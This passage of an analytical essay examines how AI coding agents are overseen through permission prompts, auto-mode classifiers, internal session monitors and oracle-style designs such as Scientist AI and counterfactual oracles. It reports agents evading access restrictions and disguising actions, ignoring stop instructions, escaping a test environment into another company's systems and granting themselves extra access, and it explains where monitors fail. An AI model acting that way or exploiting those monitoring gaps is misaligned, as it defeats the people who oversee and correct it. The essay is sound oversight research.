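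Programmers also stop their agents for reasons that have little to do with danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task and 54% because it chose a poor approach, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A safety classifier does not catch harmless but useless work. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, although 57% of the developers surveyed wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

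The prompts may also have helped people understand what their agents were doing. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners learn this mostly from what they can observe and review. People learn little from prompts they don't read, but without prompts they may never see the commands at all. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, although AI companies run monitors that review some sessions afterwards.

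Programmers can still watch the agent and interrupt it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They still seem to supervise the agent, but in a different way. But an interruption can come too late. Yan describes an agent that a safety researcher had told to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

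Responsibility has also become less clear. With prompts, a person approved each command, and a company could point to that approval if something went wrong. But 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so an approval is poor evidence that anybody understood the risk. In auto mode, a model judges the commands, and Anthropic chose its default rules and error rates. Yet Anthropic also warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. A programmer may therefore be held responsible for a command they did not choose or see.

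### Redesigning agents for the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from people's failure to read prompts. They think developers should design agents around what an overseer needs and give those needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of automated systems weakens the attention and skill needed to supervise them.

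Anthropic's test supports the claim about attention, since the testers' catch rate fell within a single session. It provides no evidence about a lasting loss of skill. The Polish colonoscopy study's evidence for such a loss is suggestive but far from conclusive.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could reward agents for writing plans that people approve without reading closely. The danger is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

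Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and the workplace. A programmer might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what assumption an approval rests on. The software could group related actions so that people review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and stop rewarding sheer volume of output. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks for matters that need no human judgement, so they could accept something like auto mode to supplement a person but not to replace one.

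Some of these ideas have experimental support. Mackworth found that observers kept up their performance better when they had breaks or were told at once whether they had caught or missed a signal. Others may work less well. Skitka's "Verify" labels did not measurably help, and users could easily start to answer a question about assumptions by rote. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that demand more thought.

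The most encouraging evidence for this approach is that the same users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of plans, so they evidently can engage with what an agent shows them. A plan covers the whole task in language a programmer can follow, and it appears before the work begins. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the common prompt that shows a single raw command gives them the least.

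But rejecting a plan is usually a different kind of decision from refusing a dangerous command. Claude Code labels the option "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. Many of the 39% may have wanted a different feature or a simpler design. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to spend time reviewing one. And more plans than commands probably need changing, so we would expect a higher rejection rate for plans even if people read both equally carefully.

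A plan leaves out what the agent will improvise, however carefully the user reads it. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. No sensible plan would have mentioned that step, which auto mode blocked. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions, so a good plan could make people less watchful once the work starts. Claude Code now offers to switch to auto mode when the user approves a plan, so the user judges the overall direction while auto mode's classifier checks each command.

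Mitchell and colleagues recommend canaries, known errors that an employer plants to see whether overseers notice them. The swapped command in Anthropic's test was in effect a canary. Planting a dangerous step in a plan would show whether the people who reject 39% of plans are also looking for danger. Regular canaries might also keep programmers more alert by making dangerous requests less rare, if programmers learned straight away what they had missed.

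## Monitors that review AI agents' work inside AI companies

Auto mode judges a command before it runs. AI companies also use monitors to review their own agents' finished sessions and alert staff to anything suspicious. The companies have good reason to watch these agents, which can use some internal systems and inspect the code for the safeguards that restrict them.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviewed AI agents' work inside the company. It was passive because it read finished sessions and left any response to staff. But the staff's responses changed how the agents behaved, and such responses can also affect how a company trains its next model.

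### How OpenAI's monitor works

The monitor is an AI model, which in March was GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it reviews each session within 30 minutes of it ending. It receives the whole record, including the user's messages, the agent's commands and their results, and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If the agent seems to have acted against the user's wishes or the company's security rules, the monitor assigns a category and severity level, and alerts staff so they can investigate.

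Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff had provoked the agents as a test. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare dangers such as scheming, where a model pursues hidden goals of its own. Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic, mainly from unusual or local set-ups, went unmonitored.

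Staff see only the sessions the monitor surfaces, partly to protect employees' privacy. They received a moderate alert about no more than one session in 10,000, so nearly everything they know about the agents' overall behaviour comes from the monitor. The literature review *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, reports that OpenAI classed getting around restrictions as "common", which still meant less than 1% of traffic. At a rate of 0.1%, 20 million sessions would include 20,000 such cases. Staff who investigated 1,000 alerts would know about most of those cases only as part of a count.

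The coverage figure applies only to internal coding work. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the OpenAI monitors that read chains of thought did not run on such tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover them. Outside investigators also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because some sessions had ended early or the software had reset, so a monitor reading the transcripts could not have flagged that activity.

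### Stopping an agent after an alert

The quickest way for staff to respond to an alert is to stop the agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), describes a later incident in which an OpenAI agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the agent 2.5 hours after that.

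The monitor could not stop the agent, but its alert led someone to do so, which closed the control loop. Nearly all the delay came after a person had started looking at the case, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

Many alerts at once could make the delay much longer. At Anthropic, people review about 50 sessions a week. At that rate, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

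Delays like these are a reason to let the monitor stop agents itself. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a later system that watches customers' agents and can block a conversation from continuing. But with some ways of connecting a customer's software to OpenAI's model, the system can only send an alert, and only to customers who have set up a way to receive one. The same monitor is therefore a controller for some customers and a passive monitor for others. Even where it can stop an agent, it may do so too late, because the agent may have completed an action before the monitor reviews it.

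### Changing the agents' instructions

Staff can also change how the agents behave in future sessions. In one case OpenAI described, an agent received the error "Access is denied". It tried several ways around the restriction and disguised part of what it was doing before switching to a method that complied. Staff concluded that the developer prompt, the standing instructions they had written for the agent, had encouraged this behavior. They revised the instructions, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

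It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to the monitor, because staff might have discovered the problem without it. Employees had separately reported some incidents. The monitor flagged all of those and others that might have gone unnoticed, so it probably led to some changes that staff would not otherwise have made.

The fall in incidents is also hard to interpret if staff measured it by counting the monitor's flags. Agents with new instructions might write less about restrictions in their chains of thought. The monitor could then flag fewer sessions even if the agents got around restrictions as often as before.

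Staff can correct only the problems they hear about, and software often determines which ones those are. Anthropic described its own arrangements in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Two AI monitors flagged suspicious exchanges, and a second stage filtered out common kinds of false alarm, discarding 95% of one monitor's flags. Software then summarised the rest to help researchers choose which sessions to read.

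The model twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing cluster. The first stage of monitoring flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the monitoring system. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it focused on signs of more catastrophic dangers.

According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic's monitors were flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week by August 2026, and people reviewed about one in 2,000 of them. Anthropic's filters should protect its reviewers from the alert fatigue that hospital staff describe. But a filter that can't recognize a certain kind of problem is likely to discard every case of it, whereas a tired nurse who misses one real case may still notice the next.

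### Adjusting a model until the monitor is quiet

Developers can use a monitor's findings to revise an agent's instructions without changing the underlying model. They can also use the findings to decide how to train the next version, which creates a slower control loop.

In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Research has found that if a monitor's verdict counts towards the score, the model can learn to hide the signs of misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave. Companies therefore try to keep their monitors' verdicts out of the score.

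*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that some pressure remains even then. Developers who repeatedly fix the problems a monitor finds, or use its findings to choose between training methods, will tend to end up with models whose remaining faults the monitor misses. The monitor's verdicts then act as a training signal through the developers' decisions instead of through the scoring software.

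Suppose a model runs destructive commands in 100 of every million sessions and overstates its results in another 100. The monitor catches 90% of the destructive commands but only 10% of the overstatements. Developers can make only one of two changes to training. The first removes 90% of the destructive commands and has no effect on the overstatements, while the second halves both.

| Version of the model | Destructive commands | Overstated results | Total incidents | Incidents flagged |
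|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| After the first change | 10 | 100 | 110 | 19 |
| After the second change | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Developers who want fewer flags will choose the first change, although the second leaves fewer incidents. The first might still be the right choice if destructive commands do more harm. It cuts flags by 81% but incidents by only 45%. It also makes the monitor less informative. The monitor now catches 17% of incidents instead of 50% because the developers have removed the faults it was good at finding, even though the monitor has not changed and the model has not tried to hide anything.

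Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors' findings "do inform our training process indirectly", though it does not train its models directly on the monitors' verdicts. It tries to limit the effect by keeping the monitors separate from the work of fixing problems. When a monitor reveals a problem, developers build a simple test that recreates it and try their fixes on that test, rather than repeatedly checking them against the monitor. They use different material for training.

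Anthropic followed this approach when early versions of Mythos Preview, during internal use, gave themselves extra access or did damage while cleaning up. Developers added training tasks that penalised this behaviour but did not copy the situations where they had seen it. If the behaviour then became rarer in those situations, the model had probably learned something that applied beyond the training tasks.

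This should weaken the slower loop, since developers who understand why a model runs destructive commands may find a cause that also explains other faults. But the monitor still influences which problems they investigate and when they consider one solved. The approach also takes time. Anthropic has left some known problems alone, such as models' tendency towards whistleblowing, because it had not studied their causes thoroughly enough.

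Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the scoring software access to the model's chain of thought. Anthropic does not know whether this affected how the model reasons. If it taught the model to leave things out, monitors that rely on the chain of thought would have less information. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company later added a new monitor to some of its riskier training tasks and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

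The case for a slower loop relies more on reasoning than on measurement, so the loop's strength at any particular company is unknown. A company could look for the loop by having people read a random sample of sessions after each round of fixes. If the share of the problems they found that the monitor had also flagged kept falling, the loop would be a likely explanation.

### How many problems get through the whole chain?

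The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined what companies have published about monitors that review finished work. Only OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have published anything. GovAI's critique, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (Jørgensen and Homewood, 2026), concludes that outsiders cannot tell from this information how well the monitoring works overall.

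Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions a dangerous model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had noticed independently. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Neither company's figures show how often reviewers escalate a real problem once they see it.

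A high catch rate at the first stage can hide large losses later. Suppose agents cause 100 serious problems, and the monitor flags 90 of them. The filters keep 80% of those 90, which leaves 72. Reviewers escalate 70% of the 72, or about 50. The company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of serious problems, although about half of the 100 never lead to any action.

In this example, improving the review would help more than improving the monitor. If the monitor flagged 99% of problems instead of 90%, about 55 would be escalated, compared with about 65 if reviewers escalated 90% instead of 70%. A company that measures only the monitor cannot discover this.

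Whether a 50% chance is good enough depends on the problem. If an agent repeatedly does something wrong, staff have several chances to notice, and with three independent chances they would notice at least once about 88% of the time. They may get only one chance to notice an action that does irreversible harm. Repeated chances also may not be independent, since a filter that discards one incident may discard similar ones for the same reason, as may have happened with the two mass deletions at Anthropic.

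Anthropic has tested the second stage once. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. With so few transcripts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring whether the changes make them discard more real problems.

GovAI wants companies to report the share of activity they monitor in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. These figures would make it possible to do the calculation above with real numbers. But GovAI says they are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. That is hard to ensure for scheming, because OpenAI reports no real cases that its staff could copy.

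### What staff can conclude from silence

OpenAI's monitor raised no alerts at the highest level in five months, but the company has said it cannot confidently estimate how many problems the monitor misses in real work. Without that estimate, the lack of alerts is hard to interpret. If there had been five real cases of scheming, a monitor that catches half of such cases would have missed all five about 3% of the time, so the lack of alerts would be good evidence that there were fewer than five. But a monitor that catches 5% of them would have missed all five about 77% of the time.

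Nobody knows whether staff take the absence of alerts from a monitor as proof that all is well, which would lead them to overlook problems it missed. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers in the companies' monitoring systems catch problems. OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work, and Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its human review.

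The reviewers may do better than the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, because the reviewers see mostly suspicious cases and know what to look for. The engineers who use the agents' work every day may be more likely to rely on the monitor too much. If they assume it will catch anything serious, they may read the agents' code less carefully. Anthropic writes that its staff do not blindly trust the model's output and usually review it. But Pistillo and colleagues quote another company document warning that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

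If engineers did become less watchful, OpenAI's comparison of the monitor with employees' reports would become less useful. Engineers would report fewer incidents, so the monitor could more easily match everything they reported. The result would look as good as before, or better, even though both the monitor and the engineers were missing more.

Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. This figure alone is weak evidence about safety, because a perfect monitor watching well-behaved agents would send people almost nothing to review. A high figure could result from many false alarms.

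Reading random sessions would reveal common problems that the monitor misses, but not rare ones. If a problem occurred in one session in 100,000, someone who read 1,000 random sessions would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

For rare problems, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, such as a hidden security hole in a code change, throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airports test their screeners similarly by adding fake weapons to live X-ray images of luggage. The results would probably be somewhat too favourable, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

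A company could also run a silent trial, hiding the monitor's alerts from some teams and comparing how many problems those teams find on their own. This would mean withholding genuine warnings, which may be acceptable only for minor problems. If those teams still knew the monitor was running, they might keep relying on it, and the trial would underestimate how much its presence had reduced their vigilance.

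Planted flaws could test for over-reliance more directly if the company chose flaws that the monitor does not flag. Reviewers would never receive those cases, so the test would have to include the engineers who use the agents' code. The company could tell some of these engineers that a monitor had checked the code and found nothing, not mention a monitor to the others, and compare how many flaws each group found.

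## Proposals for AI that only predicts or answers

AI companies monitor their agents because agents can act. Some researchers would rather build powerful AI that can only predict or answer questions, and leave every action to people. In these proposals, the main protection against the AI is that it can observe but not control.

### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

An oracle AI only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an oracle that is more intelligent than people and might have flawed goals, and finds that this is difficult even with such a narrow design. The oracle's answers could persuade somebody to let it do more.

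Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a different design, "tool AI", in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such software to trick the driver, because it has no goal that trickery would serve. He thought this distinguished a tool from an oracle, which people usually pictured as an agent locked in a box.

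A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and so could have it produce a summary instead of acting.

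The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system generates theories that might explain its data. Another answers questions by weighing those theories, and gives each answer a probability. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use it for research, including research on building safer AI, and developers to use it as a guardrail on AI agents.

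As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. The guardrail would reject the action if that probability is above a threshold.

A predictor becomes part of a controller when software uses its predictions to decide whether an agent may act, much like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI only predicts the consequences, and separate software compares the predictions with safety thresholds and can block the installation. The paper also recommends independent checks, since the predictions may be wrong.

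### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even without a guardrail, answers affect the world because people act on them. The essayist Gwern makes this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, using Karnofsky's own example of software that gives directions. People ask for directions in order to follow them, and when many drivers follow directions from the same software, traffic patterns change, sometimes for the worse. An oracle that can only answer cannot act directly, but it may still have a large effect.

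Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a hospital that withholds treatment because of a poor prognosis can make the prognosis come true. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options. Research on the model's history found that it "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

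A stable forecast is one that stays true after people have responded to it. There may be one stable forecast, several or none.

Suppose an AI publishes the risk that a bank will fail within a month. If the stated risk is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank and the true risk is 10%. If the stated risk is 50% or higher, many of them withdraw their money and the true risk is 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate, and every other forecast is wrong. One AI could forecast 10% for every such bank and another could forecast 90%, and both would have excellent records, but nine times as many banks would fail under the second AI's forecasts.

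The AI's choice of forecast largely determines what happens to the bank, but accuracy alone is not enough to decide which forecast it should give. Checking past forecasts may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape events while its forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

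Warnings often have the opposite effect. Suppose a factory takes precautions if the stated risk of an explosion is at least 50%, and the precautions cut the true risk to 10%. Otherwise it does nothing, and the true risk is 90%. Any forecast the factory receives will therefore be wrong. Forecasts of 49% and 51% would both be off by 41 percentage points, but the factory would be much safer with the 51% forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that stop themselves from coming true.

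### How scoring can reward steering

An AI has influence if its answers change what people do. It has an incentive to influence them if changing what they do would improve its score in training. The bank example requires only influence. An incentive is more worrying because training could then favour the answers that steer people most effectively.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how rewarding accuracy can create such an incentive. In a numerical example, the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. The table's average squared error measures how far the forecasts are from the results, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

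| Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is 75%. A forecast of 83% overstates the chance by more than 6 points but gets a better score, because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A system trained to minimise its error on real outcomes could therefore learn to push events towards whatever is most predictable. Bengio and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2025 about any AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions.

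With ordinary retraining, developers who started with a forecast of 70% would observe heads 74% of the time and change the forecast to 74%. They would then observe 74.8%, and after a few more rounds the forecast would be very close to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if people's responses are not too sensitive to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise it may never reach one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) has since extended the guarantee to many more situations.

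Retraining removes the reward for exaggeration but does not reliably lead to the better stable forecast. If the first forecast for the banks were 60%, then 90% of them would fail, and retraining would raise the forecast to 90%. If the first forecast were 40%, retraining would lower it to 10%. The number of banks that fail therefore depends on an arbitrary first forecast, and nothing in the system aims at either result.

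### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a way to remove the incentive. They assumed the worst about the oracle, namely that it was arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. People ask a question whose answer software can check later, such as what a company's profit will be.
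2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody has yet read.
3. A random process occasionally hides the answer, perhaps once in 100 questions.
4. If the process does not hide the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the process does hide the answer, nobody ever reads it. Software waits for the real outcome and scores the oracle on how close it came.

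The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer, as in a small silent trial. It would gain nothing by tricking people into releasing it, because they see an answer only after the oracle has received a zero for it. The scoring rule gives the highest average score for an honest estimate, so the oracle's best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the idea with arrows from causes to effects. With an ordinary oracle, arrows lead from the answer to the world, and from there to the oracle's score. In the counterfactual design, no arrow leads to the score from the world in which people read the answer.

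Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the network's forecast was hidden, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the public saw it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if the network predicted a profit of 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company made 7.8.

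The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its answers were hidden. Its published forecasts remained wrong because they predicted what profits would be if nobody read them. The stable forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's forecast raised the company's profit by 1.8, even though the network had no incentive to raise it.

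This remaining influence can be useful or harmful. Suppose the factory has a 70% risk of an explosion if nobody reads the forecast. The counterfactual oracle predicts 70%, the factory takes precautions, and the risk falls to 10%. People usually want warnings to describe what will happen if they do nothing, and this design provides that.

Now suppose that, without any forecast, rumours have given the bank a 60% risk of failing. The oracle forecasts 60%, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the risk rises to 90%. The oracle's honest forecast helped cause a bank run even though the oracle had no incentive to cause one.

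The design also limits what people can ask. The oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. If people put the same question to a second oracle after the first answer was hidden, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer, which might influence them just as much. They would therefore have to go without an answer, however urgent the question. Training could also be slow. If one answer in 100 were hidden, collecting 1,000 scores would take about 100,000 questions.

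*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so no real question has to go unanswered. But the AI's prediction of what would happen without its answer has to be accurate, and there would be fewer real cases to check it against.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. It might name one stock from a list and be scored on how well that stock performs after investors see the answer. It cannot write a persuasive message, but it still has an incentive to name a stock that will rise because it was named. Answers that are safe individually may also be dangerous in combination, since two oracles that can each choose among 32 answers can together send 1,024 different messages.

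### How Scientist AI would choose a forecast

Bengio and colleagues conceded in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI that a purely predictive AI might in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. One remedy they suggested, which resembles the counterfactual oracle, is for users to ask what would happen if the system's output had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. A second copy of Scientist AI could then assess whether revealing the answer would do harm, such as by affecting an election.

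The group's later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), takes a different approach. It treats publishing a forecast as an action whose consequences the predictor can estimate. For each number it might publish, the system estimates what the probability would be if it published that number. A forecast is stable if the published number matches the estimate. If several forecasts are stable, separate software chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If none is stable, the software can choose one that is close to stable.

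A guardrail also compares the predicted risk of harm with and without publishing the forecast, and withholds the forecast if publishing it would raise the risk too much. The table applies these ideas to the bank with the rumours.

| What the AI publishes | True risk that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| The counterfactual oracle's forecast, 60% | 90% |
| The higher stable forecast, 90% | 90% |
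| The lower stable forecast, 10% | 10% |

If the designers have specified bank failures as the harm to avoid, the 2026 design would publish 10%. That figure is accurate and publishing it saves many banks, but doing so is also deliberate steering. Under this design, people choose the direction by writing a rule in advance that others can inspect, whereas an accident of training might otherwise determine it.

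The rule could cause problems. Some banks ought to close, and a regulator might consider a quick failure less harmful than a slow one. Depositors might also learn that the system publishes the reassuring forecast whenever it can. If they stopped trusting it, they would withdraw their money despite a forecast of 10%, and the forecast would no longer be accurate.

### Training without a stake in the result

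Rules for choosing forecasts would offer little protection if the predictor had hidden goals and lied about the consequences. The 2026 paper therefore also proposes training requirements meant to prevent such goals from arising. Above all, training must never reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions based on how events turned out after release. They can add those events to a later version's data, but only as further facts to explain.

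The training data also keep facts separate from what people have said. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the data record that somebody made the claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is supposed to let the system learn from human writing without imitating the goals and deceptions in it.

Bengio and colleagues then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Under their main theorem, the probability is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same overall error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

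The theorem follows easily if C and R are small, so the argument depends on the reasons for believing they are. Bengio and colleagues think R is small because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail wrongly approves 100 crucial messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>.

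They present this figure only as an illustration, and it depends mostly on the assumption that the errors are independent. If one misunderstanding about manipulation caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be 1%. They also acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments that found many dangerous predictors would show that R is too large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

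The paper describes requirements for a system rather than a finished system, and it does not give a complete method for sorting the training data. Its safety argument also leaves out misuse, harm from honest mistakes, and harm that a single error could cause. In the bank example, one published number is enough to start a run.

The ban on choosing between versions by their results may also be hard to keep. AI developers already use monitors' findings to decide how to train the next model. A company selling forecasts would be tempted to keep the predictor whose customers did best, and it would then be making the selection that the ban forbids.

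### Is influence without an aim less dangerous?

Defenders of these proposals can accept that answers influence people and still argue that influence without an incentive is much safer. An AI that aims at a result can hide what it is doing and try another approach when the first one fails. Without such an aim, an AI will still make mistakes, but it has no reason to make them in a pattern that defeats people's attempts to correct them. Bengio and colleagues say that a system shows an aim when it reliably produces a result that would hardly ever happen by chance.

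This seems right about the danger of an AI taking power, which would probably require a long series of steps. It is less reassuring about ordinary harm. Fetal heart monitors have no goals, but they led to many extra caesareans in the trials. When many people respond to the same display in the same way, they can do a lot of harm without any coordination.

Such harm is easier to correct, at least in principle. Researchers could measure the monitors' effects because the machines did not interfere with measurement. But hospitals kept using them routinely long after the trials, so people may not change their practice even when a machine has a harmless motive or none.

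### The pressure to let a tool act

Gwern mainly argues that tool AI will not remain a tool, because users and competition push developers towards agents. Checking answers takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast AI can make the system only twice as fast. The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess tournaments that paired people with computers, the human partners at first improved the results, but by about 2007 their mistakes, sometimes as trivial as a misplaced click, were increasingly deciding games.

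Gwern adds that acting makes an AI more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can choose which data to examine or which experiments to run should learn more from the same effort. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever acting would not help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as one. Gwern is comparing the designs' performance here, not their safety. The performance gap may also be smaller than Gwern suggests, because today's language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text.

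A tool's own advice could add to the pressure. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan may well involve using the tool itself as an agent, since it may be the most capable resource they have.

Recent experience supports the economic part of Gwern's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?* notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. The move from permission prompts to automated checks is another sign of this pressure. But the pressure can be resisted. The sepsis software in the hospital trials left doctors to order antibiotics, although automatic orders would have been faster. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters can slow or even stop the shift to agents.

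Karnofsky anticipated the worry that people would race to build agents to gain power. He replied that people reckless enough to do so would probably also ignore research on making agents safe, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. Bengio and colleagues also expect some companies to build agents regardless, which is one reason they offer Scientist AI as a guardrail.

Scientist AI would not be hard to turn into an agent. In the 2025 proposal, it treats every question separately and keeps no memory between them. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer could undo this by feeding the system's own outputs and new observations into its next question.
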